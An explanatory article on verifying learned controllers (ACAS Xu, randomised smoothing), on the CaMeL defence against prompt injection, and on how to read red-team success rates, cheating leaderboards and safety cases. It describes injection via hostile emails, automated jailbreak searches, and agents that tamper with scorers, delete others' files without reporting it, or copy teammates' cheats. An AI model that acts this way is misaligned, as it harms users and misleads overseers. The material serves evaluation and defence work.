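Researchers compared early verifiers on networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its rules filled a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore developed 45 neural networks to replace the table. Each had 300 ReLUs, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes.

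*Reluplex* (2017) notes that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used to test earlier versions couldn't prove that networks accepting a continuous range of inputs have no faults. It introduces a solver that treats the network as a set of equations in which each ReLU is either on or off. Three hundred ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, but the solver splits a problem into cases only when it has to, and fixing the states of about a tenth of the ReLUs often determined the rest.

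The researchers checked ten properties, each on between 1 and 45 networks. Seven held in every network for which the solver finished. For example, 42 networks never advised "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. Two properties failed in at least one network, though the researchers later judged one of these failures acceptable. The solver ran out of time on the tenth.

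Bound propagation made these proofs much faster. A program by Wang, Pei and colleagues was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, and within four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had failed to settle in five days. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports a further 20-fold speedup on average.

### Correct decisions that still end in a near miss

All these properties concern a single piece of advice, so they don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid the intruder. That also depends on how the intruder moves and what the networks advise next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tried to prove that the whole system was safe, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

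Their method works backwards from near misses. It starts with every situation in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It then calculates where they could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the cases in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the near miss. It repeats this until it runs out of cases or reaches a pair of aircraft that started out of range of each other. Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any near miss on the original system to check that the rounding hadn't caused it.

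The backward search usually found a real near miss in less than a minute. In one near miss, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system told it to turn back. Random simulation found far fewer, with about 17 near misses in a batch of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and about one per 21 million encounters when the altitude difference was changing. Simulation also missed whole regions of possible encounters. In 150 million simulations with a changing altitude difference, it found no near miss with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

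Bak and Tran did prove safety for the rounded version of the system when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The earlier proofs about individual networks can all be correct even though the system is unsafe, because they don't cover the safety of the system as a whole.

### Why bounds loosen over an episode

A perturbation to a single decision can only change that decision's output, but in an episode a wrong action also changes the agent's situation and therefore its later observations, even if the adversary does nothing more. A verifier has to track every situation that could result.

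The verifier's approximation errors also feed back into later steps. Suppose a controller halves a robot's distance x from the centre of a path at every step, so the next position is x − 0.5x, and the robot starts within 1 metre of the centre. After ten steps, it must be within a millimetre of the centre. But a verifier that treats x and the correction 0.5x as unrelated computes a bound of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 metres after one step and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 metres, after ten.

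Keeping the formula solves this example. But with a realistic controller, verifiers often have to enclose the possible positions in a simple shape, such as a box, after each step. The box includes some positions the robot can't reach, and the verifier has to compute the next step from those as well.

A verifier can sometimes avoid following the whole episode. If every state the robot can reach next already lies within the set it started from, and that set is safe, the robot will stay safe forever. Another method uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures something like the system's energy and is zero only at the target state. The verifier proves for a whole region that

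V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state)

for some κ above zero. It also has to prove that the system can't leave the region. One step is then enough to show that the system keeps approaching its target. In the example with the robot, V could be x², which falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so κ = 0.75. Finding a suitable V for a complicated system is harder, and Li and colleagues describe ways to train a second network to serve as V alongside the controller.

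### How large a controller can researchers verify?

Some of the guarantees that hold for the longest time cover small problems. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) certified five learned cruise controllers as safe for all time. The proof covers about 96% of the starting situations, within a set distance, in which a car approaching the one in front can still avoid hitting it. The problem has only two state variables, the distance between the cars and their relative speed.

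The controllers are also easier to verify than ordinary neural networks. They are lookup tables that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each cell, so the verifier can read off the exact action. If the method can't prove that a controller is safe, it looks for an earlier moment when a different action would have avoided the problem, changes the action in the relevant cells and checks again. This repair leaves the policy unchanged in all other cells, whereas adversarial training can alter behaviour anywhere. Verification and repair took about 19 seconds per cruise controller.

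Another of their controllers, for a simulated car that had to reach a goal, showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, those runs excluded only failure rates above about 0.3%. The verifier found a possible violation after three time steps, and the controller passed after changes to 39 cells, some of which the test runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller would have failed there or the verifier's bounds were too loose.

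Ordinary networks remain difficult to verify. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), methods that track reachable states are limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, and directly verifying planners with millions of neurons is intractable. The paper leaves the planner unverified and instead verifies a small controller that keeps the robot close to the route the planner generates. The resulting guarantees cover a continuous range of starting states and routes hundreds of time steps long.

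Researchers can also make verification easier during training. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with the function needed for its proof and checks both with bound propagation. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that much recent work tracks reachable states because this scales better than other methods, although it is less general.

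### Adding noise to limit an attack

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network. The agent adds random noise to each observation before choosing an action. If the noise is much larger than anything the adversary can add, the attack barely changes the distribution of inputs the agent sees, so the agent's success rate can't change much.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a guarantee for a whole episode. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds with the noise but no attack, and σ the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the observation. The adversary has a total budget B for the episode, measured by squaring every change it makes to every number, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Then

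probability of success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and B/σ is 0.5, so the agent succeeds with probability at least Φ(1.145), or about 87%. With twice the budget, the guarantee falls to 74%. Doubling the noise as well would restore it to 87%, but only if the agent still succeeded 95% of the time with the noisier observations.

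The formula comes from the worst possible task, in which the agent succeeds whenever the noise on one number in its first observation is below 1.645σ. This happens 95% of the time. If an adversary adds B to that number, the agent succeeds only when the noise is below 1.645σ − B, and the probability of that is the bound. Kumar and colleagues proved that no adversary can do more damage than this on any task, even if it adapts to the agent's earlier actions. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the task.

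This kind of certificate doesn't require anyone to find the best attack, but testers still have to estimate p by running the agent on a sample of episodes. If the agent succeeds in 9,500 of 10,000 episodes, they can be 95% confident that p is at least about 94.6%, which lowers the guarantee from 87.4% to 86.6%.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and two simple control problems. In a single round of Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed agent's guaranteed performance under any attack within the budget was better than an undefended agent's measured performance under one practical attack. The smoothed agents did much better than the guarantee when the researchers attacked them, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the guarantee was pessimistic or their attack was weak.

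Unlike earlier certificates, this one allows some of the agent's actions to change. Zhang and colleagues had certified each action separately, which gives no practical guarantee about the total reward if any action might change, even harmlessly.

Long episodes are still a problem. The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals. An adversary needs about five times the budget to disrupt 25 rounds as badly as it could disrupt a single round, because the budget grows with the square root of the number of rounds. To keep the same guarantee against this larger budget, the agent would need five times as much noise in every frame, which would make the game much harder to play. The formula also allows for a single early change that ruins the whole game, even though each round of Pong is nearly a fresh start.

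### Guarantees from the software around a language model

A language model with billions of weights is far too large for these verifiers. The range of inputs a proof should cover is also hard to define, because two emails that differ by one word can contain opposite requests. But a developer may be able to guarantee something about the agent without proving anything about the model, much as the small controller makes an unverified planner safe to follow.

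CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for prompt injection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it separates trusted instructions from untrusted data:

1. A privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out.
2. A quarantined language model processes untrusted text, such as emails, but can't use any tools.
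3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has changed the address. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the notes. The plan alone wouldn't stop the report from going to the false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and it blocks the email if the policy forbids sending confidential files to addresses from that source.

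Unlike most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, this protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while keeping task performance comparable.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but not whether its answers are true. When the email assistant's user asks about urgent messages, the plan wouldn't include marking anything as read, so planted text couldn't make the agent do that. But the quarantined model might have to decide which messages are urgent. If it reads the whole inbox at once, a hostile email could persuade it to leave out the critical deadline, and the user would miss it even though the agent broke no policy. Having the model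 judge each message separately would limit the damage, because the hostile email could then affect only its own entry.

CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so its separation of instructions from data offers no protection against a customer who lies to get a refund. Like any agent that commits to a plan before reading untrusted text, it works poorly when the next step depends on the contents of an email.

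### When a valid proof doesn't cover the real failure

A certificate covers only the perturbations in its defined set, and that set may be very small. In the smoothing example, the budget was 0.1. Huang and colleagues' invisible attack on Atari agents changed each pixel by 0.001, which uses 0.084 of that 0.1 on a single frame of 84 by 84 pixels. Attacking a second frame brings the total to about 0.12, which is over the limit. A visible patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with each pixel changed by 0.5, would need a budget of 5. The proof also doesn't cover an opponent that lies on the ground, like Gleave and colleagues' blocker, because the agent then sees a real but unusual situation, not a corrupted image.

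The specification, which defines what counts as a failure, can leave out a harm. Kresse and colleagues' cruise controllers are certified never to hit the car in front. A controller that braked so hard that the driver behind hit the car would satisfy the same specification. Researchers left a similar gap when they checked individual pieces of ACAS Xu's advice but not whether the aircraft stayed apart.

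Proofs about whole episodes also rely on a model of the environment. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies if that car brakes. The arithmetic can differ too, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds its calculations. This rounding can change the result when an input is very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Reluplex* acknowledges that it couldn't fully guarantee its results because it used rounded arithmetic itself. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* later found that a rounding bug had made Reluplex report false violations in two safe networks.

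Attacks can help find these gaps. A red team can deliberately break each assumption in the proof, for instance by making the car in front brake or putting a patch in the camera's view. A failure under these conditions shows the developer which conditions the next proof should include, though it doesn't contradict the certificate. For CaMeL, testers could let the adversary choose every output of the quarantined model, then look for harmful results that the policies still allow. This would be a harder test than trying to fool a particular model, and its results would remain valid if the developer replaced that model.

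Attacking the agent inside the certified set is also useful, because no attack should succeed there. If one does, either the verifier has a bug or the deployed system differs from the one it analysed. One of the tools in the 2026 competition runs this kind of check automatically, comparing sampled runs of a network with the bounds it has calculated. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree about whether a network is safe, Ladner and colleagues require the tool that reports a violation to prove it with an input that makes the network fail, and the organisers then run that input.

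## How much can a decision to deploy rest on red-team results?

Nobody can yet certify everything an email assistant might do, so a developer deciding whether to release one has to rely mostly on test results, usually attack success rates. The developer compares these with the previous version's rate, a competitor's rate or a limit set in advance, and such comparisons often go wrong.

### When do two rates measure the same thing?

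Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 40% of patients on an old one survive for three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because they cover different periods. Chouldechova and colleagues use a similar example to explain why many comparisons of attack success rates fail.

Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they measure comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. For the quantities to be comparable, the tests usually need the same definition of success, the same mix of attack goals, the same attacker access and budget, and the same rule for combining several attempts at one goal.

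Red-team results can rank two agents in the wrong order if testers make more attempts per goal on one than on the other. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of working on agent A and a 20% chance of working on agent B. A's testers make 50 attempts at each goal and count the goal as achieved if any attempt works, so they report a success rate of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. B's testers make one attempt at each goal and report 20%. A looks about twice as vulnerable as B, though any single attack is 20 times as likely to work on B. With 50 attempts per goal, B's rate would have been almost 100%.

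Sometimes the ranking depends on the number of attempts. Suppose agent C always fails on 5% of goals and never on the rest, while agent D fails 1% of the time on every goal. With one attempt per goal, C fails on 5% of goals and D on 1%. With 50 attempts per goal, C still fails on 5%, but D fails at least once on about 39%. The developer can't say which agent is safer without knowing how many times a real attacker could try.

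Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect in two Llama 2 chat models. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The chance that a single reply complied stayed at about 20%, except under the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

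Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. When the researchers sent 160 undisguised requests to the smaller Llama 2 model, 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries. In the study that had supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a new attack should first check that it works better than repeating the plain request the same number of times.

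### Judges that make different mistakes

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's error rates differ between them. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. It classifies 80% of the replies from each system correctly, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal the difference in errors.

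If people check a sample of replies from each system, testers can estimate both kinds of error and solve for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives 50% for both systems. It works less well for rare failures. If the measured rate is 1% and the false positive rate could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, the true rate might be zero.

Such differences between systems occur. Earlier researchers noticed that two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Another team found that its judge was counting replies that contained only an end-of-text marker.

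Using several judges helps less than their agreement may suggest. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports a small study of a deliberately weak model in which two judges agreed on 87% of verdicts. But one judge flagged about 97% of the replies as failures and the other 90%, so they would have agreed about 87% of the time even if each had assigned its verdicts at random at those rates.

The attacks may also be invalid. The 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering ten others was supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues think it clearly would in one case, clearly would not in two, and is borderline in seven. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence about safety. An attack on an agent can be invalid because it changes something a real attacker could not, so Wallace and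 colleagues gave GPT-Red no reward for such attacks.

### A public ranking of how often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares models from many developers on 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

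Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. These are some of the published rates:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
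| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences between the models are convincing because the models faced the same scenarios and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The small differences are less certain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

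The average can also be the same whether an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario or constantly in a few. It weights all scenarios equally, regardless of how often similar situations come up in use.

Some of the tracker's columns also aren't comparable with each other. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8% for cheating and 2.9% for biological misuse, but this doesn't show that it is more likely to help with a biological weapon than to cheat. The misuse figure is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works, while the cheating scenarios involve no attacker. Rankings also change between benchmarks. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models are among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection.

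Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. The average cheating rate was 33.0% with ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest warning, though the warnings made four models cheat more. An earlier NIST audit of a hacking benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% of logs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AISI test cheated on hacking tasks. A good score on the tracker's ordinary tasks may therefore not carry over to hacking tasks.

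Red-team results for a single agent may not carry over to teams of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. If the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

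Judges that decide whether an agent cheated also make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid these errors by planting opportunities to cheat that a program can monitor. This makes the count of cheats more reliable, but presumably only for the planted ones.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, which makes independent results useful.

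### How a new version can undo an improvement

An attack success rate applies only to the version that the red team attacked, and the next version may do worse. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco, who heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used the same two automated attacks on each model. In the first, an attacking model rewrites the request persuasively and sends it once. In the second, called tree search, the attacking model writes several variants of the request, scores the replies, and keeps improving the most promising variants for up to three rounds.

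A panel of five AI judges from different companies then checked every apparent success. The headline rate counts an attack as successful if at least four of them agreed. Several other ways of counting are possible:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, at least 4 of 5 judges | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both attacks, at least 1 judge | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
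| Both attacks, all 5 judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Persuasion only | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search only | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The headline rate pools single attempts with whole searches, but in equal proportions for each model, so the comparison is fair in this respect. Fable 5 does best in every row. Whether Fable 5.1 is worse than Opus 4.8 depends on how many judges have to agree.

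The last two rows matter because Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search worked almost equally often on both models. The rates that include empty replies seem more relevant to a decision to deploy, since an empty reply gives the attacker nothing. That holds only if the released product also has whatever blocked the reply.

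The rise in success rates from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may also be due to a better attacker, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model. He argues that a better attacker should have raised the rates for persuasion and tree search about equally, whereas the rate for persuasion rose far more. He also writes that the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under tree search is "exactly zero" once unanswered attempts are left out, but his own results give 9.74% and 12.07%.

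The argument isn't very strong even with the right numbers. Persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, while tree search gives a clumsy attacker more chances. Some success rates fell, which is better evidence that the models differ. On child-safety requests, tree search succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker wouldn't cause that drop. Franco claims that the overall rate rose but doesn't claim to have measured by how much. That seems about right, but he could have settled the matter by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker model.

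No single ranking of models would suit every buyer. Opus 4.8 had a lower overall attack success rate than Fable 5.1, but attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.2% of the time against Fable 5.1. These rates don't apply to Fable 5.2, the next version, and they measure harmful replies rather than harmful actions by an agent.

A result can also stop applying when the model stays the same but the rules around it change. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of three agents play a game in which each holds some resources and decides how much to give towards a shared target. If they miss the target, a rule determines which agents are eliminated. Changing only this rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of five rules for Gemini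 3 Pro but the least safe for four of the other six models. So a developer who changes either the model or the rules needs to test the combination again.

### From findings to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a general claim, divides it into narrower ones, and gives evidence for each. Suppose a developer claims that hostile emails will not cause its assistant's users serious harm. The argument might rest on four narrower claims:

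1. The assistant can't send files to a new address without the user's approval. The evidence is the design of the permission system and tests of it.
2. Hostile emails change the assistant's summaries in fewer than 1 in 200 attempts. The evidence is a red-team campaign.
3. Staff will notice a successful attack within an hour. The evidence is a series of staged attacks.
4. The released version is the one that the red team tested. The evidence is a record of every change.

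If the red team gets the assistant to send a private file to a stranger without approval, the first claim is false. One reproduced case is enough, however many attempts it took. The developer must then fix the permission system, remove the assistant's ability to send files, or postpone the release. If the red team corrupts a summary once in 500 attempts, the second claim may survive, because it allows for some failures. The developer should choose the limit before testing begins, or they will be tempted to choose one that the assistant has already met.

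A campaign with no successful attacks also supports the second claim, but only for the version tested and for attackers with the same access as the red team and no more skill or effort. How much it supports the claim depends on whether the red team would have found a weakness if there were one. The result does not justify the broader claim that "the assistant is secure against prompt injection".

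The claims may also depend on one another. If 2% of the red team's attacks succeed and monitoring misses 10% of those, an attacker in deployment may still succeed unnoticed more than 0.2% of the time, because an attacker who knows about the monitoring will look for attacks that defeat both the agent and the monitoring. The red team should therefore attack the two together.

Chen turns the experiments with elimination rules into a procedure for writing safety cases. The procedure provisionally approves a range of rules for a given group of models and setting, lists the remaining risks and specifies what the operator must monitor. OpenAI has adopted safety cases too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also requires a review before staff may use a new research model, and another before release. Staff use can supply some of the evidence from real work that tests lack, although staff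 are unlikely to attack the model as outsiders would.

Some developers have acted on inconclusive test results without waiting for proof of harm. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. A safety case for such a model has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, which gives the red team a more specific target than the model alone.

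### What do governments require?

Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They add that testing has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They think several layers of safeguards make a system more robust than any single layer can.

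In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write them into law.

Some American states now have such laws. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

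Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). If auditors can see the original records, they could check the red-team evidence, including whether the developer left out an unsuccessful campaign or changed the model after testing it.

### What a usable report must state

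Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, make sure the attack goals would really cause harm, and report the judge's errors separately for each target and type of attack. Franco kept every judge's individual verdict, which let him test other ways of counting. Khandelwal suggests reporting how many attempts each success took. Every task in that study eventually produced a failure, but nine of the original ten reasoning tasks failed on the first attempt, compared with four of the original ten instruction-following tasks.

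For the email assistant, a report that someone could use in deciding whether to release it would state the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, its instructions, tools, permissions and filters, with dates |
| Threat model | The attacker writes the body of one email and sees only the assistant's replies |
| Definition of success | The assistant takes the harmful action, whether or not the user could notice |
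| Effort | Twenty people for two weeks and one automated attacker, all revising their attacks after each failure |
| Success rates | The share of attempts that worked, and the share of goals achieved within 1, 10 and 50 attempts |
| Results by goal | Separate rates for leaking a file, deleting a message and corrupting a summary |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each rate, allowing for attacks that are near copies |
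| Judge errors | The share of real successes missed and of failures wrongly flagged, from runs that people checked |
| Exclusions | Invalid attacks, unanswered attempts and unfinished campaigns, with the reasons for leaving them out |
| Ability to find faults | The number of deliberately planted faults that the same team found |
| Serious failures | Each one reproduced, with the fix and the result of new attacks on the fixed version |
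| Expiry | The changes to the model, tools or permissions that would require a new test |
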